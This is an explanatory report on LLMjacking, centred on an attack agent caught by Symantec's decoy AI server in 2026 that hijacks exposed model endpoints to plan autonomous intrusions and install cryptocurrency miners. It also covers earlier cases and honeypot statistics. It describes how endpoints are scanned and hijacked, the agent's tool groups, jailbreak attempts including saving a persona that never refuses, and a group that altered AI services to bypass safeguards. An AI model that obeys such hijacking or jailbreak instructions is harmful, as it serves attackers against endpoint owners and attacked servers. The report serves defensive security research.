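# The AI attack agent that Symantec caught running on hijacked AI models (October 2026)

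## How AI models are served, and how their use can be stolen

On 21 October 2026 the security company Symantec published an account of an AI agent that attackers had built to run cyberattacks. Poireault reported in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) that the attackers designed the agent to find and hijack other people's unprotected AI models on the internet and use them to plan its moves, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec has the agent's full instructions because the operators sent them to a decoy that they mistook for a real model.

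Both the theft and the capture depend on the ordinary way in which programs send work to AI models.

### Endpoints, keys and tokens

Most people use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that writes text, through a chat window. Programs such as customer-service bots and coding assistants use the same models by sending requests over a network to an endpoint. An endpoint is an address where software receives text, runs the model on it and returns the output. Any program that can reach the endpoint and format a request correctly can use the model, unless the software there checks who sent the request.

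Companies that sell access to commercial models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run the models on machines they control and require each request to carry proof of whose account should pay. That proof is usually an API key, a long secret string. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts.) Anyone who has the key can generally spend on the account until the owner notices and cancels the key.

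Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They count both input and output tokens, and usually charge more for output. A short question costs a fraction of a cent, but automated use can get expensive quickly. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) cites Google research on an attacker who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim organisation with nearly $1 million in token costs. That is more than 17 calls a second at under $2 a call, so many of the calls probably involved a lot of text or went to expensive models.

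A self-hosted model runs on a machine that its user owns or rents. Many developers publish models for anyone to download, and free software such as Ollama lets a person set up an endpoint for one in minutes. The owner pays for hardware and electricity rather than a fee per token, and every request takes processing time away from other work. Often the endpoint requires no key. Ollama requires no password by default, as *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) explained, so once an owner makes the server reachable from the internet, it will process requests from anyone who finds it. Researchers have counted roughly 175,000 such servers.

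Security researchers call the unauthorised use of either sort of model LLMjacking. The owner of a stolen key eventually sees a bill, but the owner of an open server may notice only that the machine is busy because, as Clark noted, a local server has no quota and produces no invoice. The thief gets free computing, and Symantec's researchers pointed out that routing work through a stranger's endpoint also keeps operators anonymous and lets them avoid the bans that providers impose for abuse. If the thief uses a stolen key, any ban falls on the victim's account.

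### Where the open endpoints are

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) lists four kinds of target that the agent Symantec captured looks for. The simplest is a self-hosted model server that its owner left open, which a thief can use with nothing but its address. The drawback for the thief is that a model small enough to run on an office computer is usually much weaker than the best commercial ones.

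A company gateway is a program that takes requests from a company's staff and internal applications, attaches the company's API key, and forwards them to commercial model providers. This lets the company keep its keys in one place and track spending. But if the gateway accepts requests from anybody, a stranger can use strong commercial models on the company's account without seeing the key.

Internal test systems set up in a hurry are another target. A developer who wants to try out a model for an afternoon may start a server on a rented cloud machine without a password, then forget about it. The server may use a self-hosted model or a paid account. It is attractive to attackers because probably nobody is reading its logs.

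The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, and an MCP server is the program on the tool side. Most MCP servers don't run a model. An MCP server lists the actions it offers, such as searching a company's documents or looking up a customer's record, and performs them on request. A stranger who reaches an open MCP server can use those tools, which may be worth more than computing power.

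Most such systems accept requests in the same format, which makes it easier to search the whole internet for them. OpenAI published the format for requests to its own models, and other companies and open-source projects copied it so that customers could switch suppliers by changing little more than an address, a key and a model name. Programmers call this an "OpenAI-compatible" interface. Because many products share it, a scanner can send the same harmless-looking request, asking which models are available, to address after address and keep those that return a list in the expected form.

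Markovic wrote that this is why a single scanner can find all four kinds of target. The explanation fits MCP servers less well, because MCP has its own message format. But that format is also a shared standard, so the scanner's author has to add only one more type of probe.

The same compatibility helps attackers once they have found a server. In June 2026, Clark's team at Sysdig, a cloud security company, watched an attack tool send its model requests to an open Ollama server. Some requests named commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which an Ollama server does not have. Clark concluded that the operator had redirected a tool that could work with paid services to a free substitute.

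### How a model's text becomes action

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or contact a website by itself. An AI agent combines a language model with software that carries out the actions the model selects and returns the results to it.

Suppose an agent waters a garden. Its software can read a moisture sensor in a flower bed and open a water valve for a given number of minutes. The gardener asks the agent to water the tomatoes if the soil is dry.

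The software begins by sending the model a request that contains the gardener's task, some standing instructions (such as never running the valve for more than fifteen minutes) and two tool definitions. A tool definition is a text description of one action the software can perform, with the action's name, its purpose and the details it needs, such as which bed and for how long. The model returns structured text naming the sensor tool and the tomato bed. This text has no effect in the garden until the software acts on it. The software reads the text, queries the sensor, gets a reading of 12 percent and sends the model a second request with the reading added. This time the model's output names the valve tool, the tomato bed and ten minutes. The software opens the valve and reports the result in a third request. The model then returns an ordinary sentence that names no tool, and the software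 stops.

An attack agent uses the same loop with other tools. Symantec's researchers called the hijacked model "a reasoning engine that plans and drives the attack", but the attackers' own modules do the scanning, break into systems and install unwanted software. The party whose model is hijacked supplies the planning unknowingly, and the modules attack other victims.

A developer can also put a check between the model's text and the software's action. The gardening software could reject a request for forty minutes of water, or show each proposed action to a person and wait for approval. The second arrangement is called a human in the loop, and the captured agent's operators wanted to do without it. Attackers also use checks. In one version of the tool that Clark described, the model may only propose attempts, and a separate program decides whether each one worked, so a mistaken report of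 success from the model has no effect.

A model can use tools that are installed on a different machine. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that in March 2026 someone connected a desktop program to an Ollama server and sent it definitions for 150 tools, all from an MCP server made for offensive security work. None of the tools had to be installed on the Ollama server.

### Why a decoy can capture so much

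In the garden example, the second request had to include more than the sensor reading. Model interfaces commonly keep no memory between requests, so each time the software has to send the standing instructions, the task, both tool definitions and everything that has happened so far. Some providers offer to store the conversation themselves, but the widely copied request format does not rely on this.

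Resending the instructions and history every round is expensive. Suppose an agent's instructions and tool definitions come to P tokens and each round adds r tokens of history. Over n rounds, the software sends nP + rn(n − 1)/2 tokens in total. With invented but reasonable figures of 10,000 tokens of instructions, 500 tokens a round and 100 rounds, the total is about 3.5 million tokens, of which fewer than 60,000 are new material. Developers cut the cost by trimming old history, and many providers discount repeated text, but the instructions must still be sent every round. Over 100,000 rounds, the instructions alone would add up to a billion tokens, which gives an attacker a reason to prefer an endpoint that somebody else pays for.

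Whoever runs the endpoint can also read the instructions sent to it. This is normally a provider or the server's owner, but it can be a researcher running a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a vulnerable system to record what attackers do. Symantec's honeypot imitated an unprotected AI service. Such a decoy can receive a first request without a working model if it returns a convincing list of models when a scanner requests one.

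Few visitors go on to use the models. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) described 14 decoys that his company, Vectoral, put online in late October to gather data for its fraud-detection product. They imitated Ollama, vLLM (another program for serving models) and a gateway called LiteLLM. Over four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Roughly three-quarters of the requests were only for information such as model lists or version numbers, and about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything. A honeypot operator may therefore record a lot of scanning before receiving any instructions worth studying.

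A decoy model lets researchers read the instructions behind an attack agent's actions. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend honeypots that attract autonomous attackers and record what they do inside a network, but these show only the agent's actions, so researchers have to guess at the instructions. Clark's team had to do this in May 2026, when it followed an agent's intrusion but could not observe the model. A month later, the model ran on a server that the team could observe, so the team could read the instructions.

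How much a single request reveals depends on how the attackers built their tool. The tool Clark described sent the instructions for one stage of an attack at a time, and his team pieced the whole together from sessions on two separate days. The agent in Symantec's case sent its entire working prompt at once, along with around 74 tool definitions. However, a tool definition only describes an action, and the code that would carry it out stays with the attackers. A first request also contains no results, because the software has not yet acted on the model's instructions.

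## 2024 to June 2026: from stolen cloud accounts to a stolen model that runs an attack tool

### Stolen cloud accounts

Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024, in a report on a cloud account break-in. The name follows "cryptojacking", an older term for stealing computing power to mine cryptocurrency. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) reports that the attackers got in through website software with a flaw known since 2021, copied the cloud credentials they found there, and used them to try to reach Claude models that the cloud company hosted.

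The attackers had a script that could test stolen credentials against ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the AI platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It checked which models a credential could reach and what limits applied, without running real queries. Where possible, it also checked whether the owner was recording prompts. Amazon's standard activity log records calls to a model but not their text, so nobody could later read the attackers' prompts unless the owner had switched on a second log.

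The script also referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that puts many accounts behind one address. Customers send requests to the proxy, which picks a key and forwards the request, so a seller can charge for access without handing over any keys. Brucato inferred that the attackers meant to sell access to other criminals, though the report documents no sale.

Brucato also calculated what such a theft could cost. Amazon then limited Claude 2 to 500,000 tokens a minute and charged $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens. If half the tokens are input and half output, a thousand cost $0.016 on average, so a thief who stays at the limit runs up $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Using four of Amazon's regions at once brings the daily total to $46,080. Sysdig's figure of $46,000 a day is therefore calculated from list prices at maximum use, and no victim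 in the report paid it. Input alone would cost half as much. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) later put some victims' actual costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Later in 2024 Sysdig raised its worst-case estimate to more than $100,000 a day. CyberInsider, citing the same research, reported that requests had risen tenfold by July and that most were for role-playing conversations. Some of the users were in Russia and other sanctioned countries, where the big AI companies restrict access. Most of these thieves apparently wanted a chatbot they couldn't get or didn't want to pay for.

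### A market for stolen access

Attackers soon got better at using the accounts they broke into. Cloud companies leave many models switched off until a customer asks for them, which Brucato had said slows attackers more than it stops them. In a later Sysdig post, also called *LLMjacking*, Morin (2026) wrote that attackers began trying to switch on models their victims had never used. They also added the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to their target lists within days of its release. By 2025, according to Clark, a black market had formed in which proxies passed on billions of stolen tokens.

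Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes one such business, a group that the company calls Storm-2139 and that is the subject of a Microsoft lawsuit. Microsoft alleges that its members collected customers' credentials from public sources, where the owners had presumably left them by accident, and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They then allegedly altered the services to produce material that the safeguards would normally block, and resold access with instructions for making such material.

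Microsoft divides the group into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote the tools, and the providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels. Many of the users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website that the group depended on. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members speculated online about who the ten were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to blame someone else. In one email, an anonymous informant alleged that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

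Storm-2139's customers were paying mainly for pictures. Microsoft's account doesn't mention anyone using a stolen model to plan a computer attack.

### Open Ollama servers

Thieves could also use self-hosted models, which didn't require a stolen key. Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on until the owner changes a setting, but some owners probably open their servers without realising it. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Ollama's own example for Docker, a tool for packaging and running software, makes the server reachable from outside by default. A common Linux firewall tool doesn't stop this, because Docker routes traffic around it.

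Users have been asking Ollama for a built-in password since October 2023. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that a contributor submitted working code for one, but Ollama's founder turned it down in September 2024 and recommended putting a separate proxy in front of the server. LeakIX, which searches the internet for exposed systems, called this negligence. Ollama held that owners need different kinds of login and can add their own.

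The figure of 175,000 open servers comes from a survey by Censys, which scans the whole internet, and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) covered the results in January 2026 and put China's share of the hosts at a little over 30%.

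That total is cumulative, so it is much larger than the number of servers open on any one day. The scanners detected 36% of the hosts only once, while about 23,000 hosts, 13% of the total, accounted for nearly 76% of the detections. If the researchers identified hosts by IP address, they may also have counted some home machines more than once, because home internet providers often change their customers' addresses.

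Just over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling. Ollama attaches this label to a model, so it doesn't show that the host's owner has connected any tools, although SentinelOne took it to mean that the hosts could run code and contact other systems. Such a model is still enough for an attacker who supplies the tools. About 5,000 of the more capable hosts were reachable 87% of the time on average, which would suit a program that needs a model for hours.

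Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which fits on a good home computer.

Other counts differ widely. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* by LeakIX and insecurestack, and a scan by the security company Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen, each count the servers visible at roughly one time. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives the highest figure but includes no counting method.

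| Date | Who counted | Method | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cisco Talos, cited by insecurestack | Search of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines | 1,139 |
| About September 2025 | Censys | Snapshot, confident matches only | 10,600 |
| 293 days, mostly in 2025 | SentinelOne and Censys | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| February 2026 | LeakIX | Current results of its own scanner | 12,269 |
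| April 2026 | insecurestack | Shodan search | Over 25,000 |
| May 2026 | Cyera | Not stated | About 300,000 |
| 10 November 2026 | Rapid7, cited by Cornelißen | Single scan | 7,675 |

An attacker searching on a given day can probably expect to find between several thousand and a few tens of thousands of servers, which is also about the size of SentinelOne's persistent core. The figures can't be read as a trend. Even the two Shodan searches aren't fully comparable because, as insecurestack acknowledged, Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama in between. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) is better evidence of growth. It reported that exposures rose by more than 60% over nine months, though for AI tools of all kinds.

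Some of the servers in these counts are decoys, known as honeypots. Censys found more than half of its apparent Ollama hosts on one Amazon network and suspected that many of them were honeypots, because individual machines there offered an implausible number of unrelated services.

Anyone who reaches an open Ollama server can add models to it, and the additions appear in its model list. Rapid7 also found signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%). The model lists on 3,091 of them contained what looked like markers left by visitors, and some markers from June were still there in November.

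The list on 1,190 servers included gpt-4o, gpt-4 and claude-3-opus, commercial models that nobody can download. Cornelißen presumed that these were small models under false names. Visitors may have renamed them so that a tool built to request a commercial model would get a reply instead of an error, or to make buyers think the server offered a better model.

An open server can sometimes give access to stronger models too. Rapid7 found that 79% of the servers had at least one model that runs in Ollama's own cloud. If the owner has signed in, a stranger may be able to use that model on the owner's account. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it couldn't tell how many owners had signed in.

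### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

In December 2025 the AI security company Pillar Security began recording visits to a decoy that imitated common mistakes in setting up AI systems. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) lists the mistakes attackers were exploiting: Ollama servers without a password, open OpenAI-compatible endpoints, MCP servers without access controls, test systems with public addresses, and customer-service chatbots that accepted unlimited requests. By the end of January the company had counted 35,000 attack sessions.

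Accounts differ on how long this took, though the difference hardly affects the finding. Cohen and Fogel's fuller report gives 40 days, but its average of 972 sessions a day implies 36. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a two-month window, probably because the observation fell in two calendar months. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that a separate set of decoys, run by the internet-scanning tracker GreyNoise, recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Analysts judged that those visitors were mainly gathering information for later attacks, so a large number of sessions doesn't mean a large number of stolen answers. Lenhard's decoys showed the same.

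Cohen and Fogel described a business with three parts. The first was a network of bots that searched the internet for open AI endpoints and catalogued them. The second checked these endpoints by trying placeholder keys that developers sometimes leave in place, listing the available models and judging the quality of their output. The third was a website, marketed as "The Unified LLM API Gateway", that sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the normal price. It advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

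Pillar traced the checking to the same block of internet addresses that hosted the shop, and the shop's administration page showed the operator's alias, "Hecker". The evidence linking the scanning to the operation is weaker and rests mostly on timing. The checks came on average two to eight hours after public scanning, and Cohen and Fogel concluded that the operator either ran scanners or read the results that services such as Shodan and Censys publish. Using published results would make the business cheaper to run because the operator wouldn't have to do the scanning.

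The shop couldn't have gotten genuine commercial models from open Ollama servers alone. It would have needed stolen keys or open company gateways.

By late January, 60% of the traffic to Pillar's decoy came from visitors looking for MCP servers. Cohen and Fogel attributed this traffic to someone other than the shop's operators and found no confirmed link between the two. They thought the visitors wanted to get further into companies' networks through the servers' tools, which sometimes include a command line. Morin's summary a month later lists attacks on MCP servers as part of Operation Bizarre Bazaar, but Pillar's report describes the two campaigns as separate.

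### June 2026: an attack tool on someone else's model

On 12 June 2026 Clark's team at Sysdig saw somebody connect an attack tool to an open Ollama server. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours. The tool connected again on 14 June for three more sessions totalling about six and a half hours. The connections came from four addresses at home and small-business internet providers in India, and Clark attributed them to one operator because the instructions and targets were the same. Clark described the server as misconfigured and never called it a honeypot, but Sysdig could read what was sent to it.

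Sysdig named the tool VAPT after an abbreviation in its code. VAPT stands for "vulnerability assessment and penetration testing", the security industry's term for looking for weaknesses in a system with the owner's permission.

VAPT divides an attack into stages and sends the model separate instructions for each. The model first reads the text that a network service returns when a program connects to it, and uses it to identify the software and its version. It then compares these with known vulnerabilities and discards those that don't apply. If the target is a website, the model reads its pages and suggests places to probe. In other stages, it writes a test attack for a particular vulnerability, or input that makes a login page's database reveal information. Once the tool can read files on the target, the model plans which ones to fetch, picks out passwords and keys, and chooses the next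 step towards administrator rights. An orchestrator runs the sequence until the tool can execute commands on the target.

Each set of instructions gave the model a narrow job and a fixed output format, so that ordinary software could read the result. Many also required the model to treat text from the target as data and never to follow instructions in that text. The developer had evidently considered that a website's owner might plant text to mislead a visiting AI.

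Clark found two versions of the orchestrator. In one, the model had a general tool for sending web requests, ready-made components for things models often write incorrectly, and scans that tested many possibilities in one call. When an attempt worked, the tool saved it as a template it could reuse with other commands.

In the other version, the model could only propose attempts, and separate code judged them. The instructions described this as a guarantee against false positives. Such a check is especially useful with hijacked models, since many are small and make more mistakes.

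The tool requested at least seven models by name. Four were downloadable: versions of Mistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5 with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama with its safeguards removed, which the tool requested only in its first probes. The other three, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, are commercial models from 2024, so their names may have been old default settings.

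Clark gave several reasons for thinking the tool was still in development. On the first day it began with few stages, and five more, including the orchestrator, appeared about three hours in. The stages for planning file reads and extracting passwords followed that evening, and stages for sorting through a copied database arrived in the last ninety minutes. The developer was also rewriting existing instructions. The stage for reading websites went through three versions, and the tool typically used a version for dozens of requests before the next one replaced it. On 14 June the full set was there from the first request. One set of instructions named a file in the tool's source code, which suggests that somebody maintains the software.

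All the targets were on private networks, unreachable from the public internet. The operator had set up made-up web applications for practice, and on 14 June also used a range of addresses that matches the training labs of Hack The Box, a company that teaches legal hacking. Clark's report doesn't give a success rate. The password extraction stage ran well over a hundred times, more than any other, so the tool had probably obtained many files from the practice machines, unless the developer was feeding it samples.

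Clark called the operator a "threat actor" throughout but admitted that the intention behind the tool was "still unclear" and that it might have legitimate uses. The capture fits a student or a professional tester about as well as a criminal, because all of them would want to try a new tool on practice machines first. The instructions repeatedly described the testing as authorised. Clark didn't accept this as evidence, though it would have been true of machines the operator had set up. But the operator had no permission to use the Ollama server, which Clark noted was illegal whatever the tool was for. Clark and Morin discussed the case in August on The CyberWire's *Who let the AI hack?* (2026), a podcast whose show notes again described a tool under development and mentioned no victims.

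Sysdig published its findings on 17 June, four months before Symantec announced that it too had caught an attack tool using someone else's model to plan its moves. VAPT may not have been the first such tool to be caught either, given the visitor with offensive security tools that Zenity Labs had seen in March. VAPT's instructions covered breaking into a target and searching it, and Clark reported no stage for finding more models to hijack. Symantec's agent, by contrast, was built to look for more models, and Markovic wrote that its operators also wanted it to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

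## Summer 2026: what Symantec's decoy AI server recorded

Symantec's decoy imitated an AI service that its owner had left open to the internet. Antipov (2026) reported in *Нейросети начали сбиваться в банды и взламывать все подряд* that the decoy answered the captured agent's request with a standard message and ran none of the agent's tools. Priti More and Susmit Yenkar wrote the company's account of what the decoy caught.

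That reply probably ended the exchange, because it didn't name a tool for the agent's software to run. So the decoy recorded the instructions the operators sent, but not how the agent would have behaved once a real model started planning.

### The 127,000 requests

The decoy received more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses. According to Poireault, the count runs from the day Symantec set up the decoy until the report came out on 21 October, so it includes weeks of traffic after the capture.

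Markovic wrote that most of the requests came from visitors who were looking for model endpoints, trying stolen API keys, or asking for configuration files. Those with stolen keys may have hoped that a company gateway would accept the keys, or wanted to test a key without contacting the provider directly. Programs often keep passwords and keys in configuration files, and a badly set up web server will send these files to anyone who requests them by name. Scanners try this on every web server they find, so some of the 127,000 requests probably had nothing to do with AI.

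Antipov pointed out that the figure is not a count of attacks by the captured agent. The press accounts mention only two specific requests, one with the agent's instructions and one with a cryptocurrency miner.

The average address sent about six requests at most, since "tens of thousands" of addresses means at least 20,000. The number of addresses is a poor guide to how many people were behind the traffic, because some people use many addresses and some addresses serve many people.

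### What usually arrives at a decoy

Another decoy collected nearly as many requests in a month. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment that an outside researcher documented in April 2026. The researcher disguised a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, as a powerful private AI server. It appeared to run a strong Chinese coding model with its safeguards removed, and to have an MCP server that could provide credentials. It actually held 500 saved answers from a real model, and a small script picked the one that best fitted each question.

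Shodan found the server within three hours, and visitors began asking about its capabilities an hour later. Over the month it received more than 113,000 requests, about 26,000 of them (23%) aimed at AI systems. The rest were presumably the probes that any new server attracts.

Kaspersky gives no total for attempts to use the model, but there were 175 in the last week. Most of the examples it lists are ordinary tasks that people wanted done for free. One visitor asked for an erotic novel, another wanted information extracted from a microprocessor's technical documentation, and a third was sorting social media posts about new software vulnerabilities. Someone also tried to reach Anthropic's models through the server. The researcher saw no attempts to run code on the machine or take it over, which surprised Kaspersky enough to suspect gaps in the logging.

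Lenhard published a fuller breakdown of the 426,832 requests to Vectoral's decoys. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| What the visitor was doing | Share of requests | Addresses | Requests per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing models, checking versions and whether the server was working | 76.5% | 9,853 | 33 |
| Looking for passwords, keys and configuration files | 7.5% | 1,362 | 24 |
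| Attacking software the decoys did not run | 6.4% | 1,427 | 19 |
| Using the model, including test questions | 5.8% | 630 | 39 |
| Trying to defeat safeguards or extract hidden instructions | 1.8% | 32 | 240 |
| Looking for MCP servers and other agent tools | 1.4% | 2,161 | 3 |
| Tampering with models or administration functions | 0.7% | 342 | 9 |

Some addresses appear in more than one row. Lenhard's text gives 2,161 as the number of requests for MCP servers, but 1.4% of all requests is about 6,000, so 2,161 is probably the number of addresses, as shown in the table.

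Lenhard said jailbreaks, or attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, were rare. Few senders tried them, but the 32 addresses in that row sent an average of about 240 requests each. One sender instructed the model to act as a tool for offensive security work. A related campaign, partly in French, tried to save a new model on the server with a persona that never refuses, presumably so that later requests wouldn't need the jailbreak.

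Other decoys also recorded mostly searches for endpoints. Between February and June 2026, decoys run by Zenity Labs received tens of thousands of requests, from hundreds of addresses, to check whether a server was working and which models it had. These requests contained no attack.

Other visitors target the server rather than the model. GreyNoise described a campaign that abused Ollama's function for downloading models. The attackers gave their own address as the download source, so that a vulnerable server would contact them and reveal that it could be made to connect to outside machines. Activity peaked over Christmas 2025, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. Most of the attacks had the same signature, which SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* described as a sign of automated tools. Vectoral's decoys received similar requests a year later. Some visitors also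 tried to replace the model being served. Lenhard considered this the most novel attack in the data, because whoever controls a model's output can alter the tool calls it sends to other people's software.

### Visitors who test the model first

Many visitors to Vectoral's decoys checked that a real model was answering. The most common test was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, and the numbers changed every time so that a saved answer would be wrong. One client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times. A reseller might do this to check that a server on its list still works.

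The researcher in Kaspersky's account saw a program that identified itself as LLM-Scanner visiting from seven cloud providers in eight countries. By the third week, it had begun sending simple abstract questions to tell a live model from a decoy with saved answers.

A decoy that returns a standard message would fail tests like these, and a careful attacker would leave before sending anything valuable. The captured agent's operators sent everything, so either they didn't test the endpoint or they used a check the decoy could pass, such as asking for a list of models. Symantec's decoy was therefore more likely to catch careless operators than careful ones, and the captured agent may not be typical of the attack tools in use. A more realistic decoy would help, but one that runs a real model costs more and might assist an attack.

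Symantec wasn't alone in catching someone who wanted a model for offensive work. Zenity Labs reported that a visitor to an Ollama server in March offered it 150 tools from HexStrike AI. HexStrike AI is free software, and Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, now includes it, so a visitor can offer a model a long list of attack tools without having written any of them.

Two days before Symantec's report, the security company Sekoia published *A honeypot's tale* (2026), which describes a decoy server running Flowise, a platform for building AI applications. A Flowise server connects models to a company's databases, passwords and tools, so a thief can get much more from it than free use of a model. One attacker stole the decoy's credentials and then tried to use its AI agent to help plan attacks, giving it the results of real reconnaissance to analyse. Sekoia described this use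 as interactive, whereas the operators of the agent that Symantec caught wanted the model to keep working without them.

### The agent's instructions and the miner

The first of the two requests that Symantec singled out arrived in the summer of 2026. Antipov reported that it included the agent's instructions, tool definitions, and a record of three earlier runs.

The second request came a day later from a different address. It was a prompt to decode a string of characters, described only as a command to run. Symantec's researchers decoded the string and found a script for installing XMRig, a widely used open-source program for mining the cryptocurrency Monero. The script was also meant to hide the miner and erase logs. Symantec kept a copy and didn't run it.

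Monero suits this kind of theft because a hijacked machine can mine it with an ordinary processor and doesn't need a graphics card. The script looked for folders belonging to go2rtc, a program that streams video from cameras, and Markovic wrote that the script appeared to be written for camera servers. These servers would be convenient for a thief because they usually run day and night and their owners may rarely check them.

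The second request is the only sign of what kind of machine the miner was for. If the same people sent both requests, camera servers were probably among their targets, but if not, we can't learn anything about the captured agent from the script.

There are decent reasons to suspect that both requests came from the same sender. They reached the same decoy a day apart, and installing miners was one of the captured agent's jobs. Lenhard's figures showed that few visitors to a decoy send the model any work, and the jobs in Kaspersky's account were mostly tasks like writing novels. Two mining-related requests so close together would be something of a coincidence if they came from different senders. Markovic also called the second address "rotated", which implies that the sender had switched addresses.

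But a change of address can't show that the sender was the same, because attackers rotate addresses and unrelated visitors also have different ones. The decoy was also busy, and would have averaged more than 400 requests a day even if Symantec had put it online at the start of January. XMRig is free and popular with criminals, so two groups could easily have used it independently.

The form of the second request is also odd. The sender may have wanted to infect the decoy, hoping that it had a tool for running commands and would run the decoded string. But the decoy was posing as an AI service, and the script was looking for camera software. The sender may have tried the same general script on every machine. Or perhaps the agent or its operators already had the script and wanted a model's help with it.

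The owner of an infected camera server could also have found the string and asked a free model what it did, without knowing where the model came from. This is speculation, but a similar mix-up has happened. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, from August 2026, describes a decoy whose address somebody had added to a service offering "free" models. The decoy then received a real programming session, with its history, the contents of folders and a list of the tools on the user's machine. The sender was apparently just trying to write software.

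The same possibility affects the first request, though less. Its contents leave little doubt about the purpose, but they don't show that the operators found the decoy themselves. The operators could have got the address from a list or a reseller.

It seems more likely than not that the same sender made both requests, but the evidence is only that they were close in time and both involved mining. A shared cryptocurrency wallet or download server would be much better evidence. Neither Poireault nor Antipov reports one, and Poireault calls the second "a separate request".

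### Why the decoy can't count victims

The decoy recorded only attempts on a machine that Symantec owned, so its record doesn't show whether an operator sent the same instructions to real servers, or to how many. The number of requests also can't be used to estimate the agent's activity across the internet, because nobody knows what share of its traffic a single decoy would attract.

The decoy's record would be missing two groups of victims. The first is owners of real AI servers, who might have paid for the agent's planning and could find traces of it only if they had logged what their models received. The second is owners of any other machines the agent attacked. Those attacks would have come from wherever the operators ran the agent's tools, so the traffic would never have passed through the decoy.

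The 127,000 requests were visits to a decoy, but Symantec also investigates attacks on real organisations by examining the machines that attackers have broken into. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, published in November 2026, reports that Symantec had investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them in September.

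## How the captured agent was designed to work

Symantec has the captured agent's plan but no record of the agent carrying it out. Under the plan, the agent would find an AI model that somebody else pays for, use it to choose targets, break into them, install cryptocurrency miners, and start again.

### The intended cycle

The agent needs a model to make decisions, so ordinary scanning software has to find the first one. Antipov reported that the operators wanted model servers they could use without a password or with a stolen API key.

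The attackers' software then sends the model its instructions and the definitions of about 74 tools. From here the loop works as in the garden example, with the attackers' modules carrying out the actions. The model might first choose a scanning tool and a range of addresses. The scanning module would return a list of servers and the software each appears to run. The model could then pick a server and a tool for breaking into that kind of software. If the module got in, the model might next choose to copy the database, collect passwords and keys, and install a miner.

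The model has to match tools to servers, but it doesn't have to write the attacks, because the operators have already built them into the modules.

Poireault listed reinfecting old targets among the planned actions. Reinfection suits mining, which earns money only while the miner is running. An owner who deletes a miner may not fix the weakness that allowed the infection, so the same attack can work again. The attackers' software would have to store the list of old targets, since the model retains no data between requests.

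The lack of memory also helps the attackers, because if an owner shuts down a hijacked model, the software can send the same instructions and history to another one. The credentials the agent steals may include API keys for AI services, which would give it more models to use. It's unclear whether the captured agent could switch models without its operators' help.

For years, criminals have run programs that scan, infect, mine and reinfect by fixed rules, without a language model. These programs are faster than a model and cost almost nothing per decision. But a model can respond to things the programmer didn't plan for, such as an unusual error message or a password in one system that opens another.

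### What the 74 tools do

Antipov (2026), in *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий*, gave the most detail on the tools. By function, they fall into roughly five groups:

- Scanning tools search the whole internet for reachable servers and check them for weaknesses.
- Break-in tools attack widely used software for building websites and writing code.
- Other tools use a vulnerable server to reach local files, or internal systems that outsiders can't contact directly.
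- Data tools copy databases and collect credentials.
- Control tools run commands on remote machines and manage a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that one operator controls.

Markovic noted that the request defined far more tools than the handful listed in the prompt's summary. The developers may have kept adding tools without updating the summary. The model could still select the unlisted tools, because the request includes every definition. But a long list uses up tokens and gives a weak model more chances to pick the wrong one.

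### Two kinds of victim

The owner of the hijacked model would pay for the planning. The owner of each server that the modules attack would lose data and credentials, and then computing power once the miner is running.

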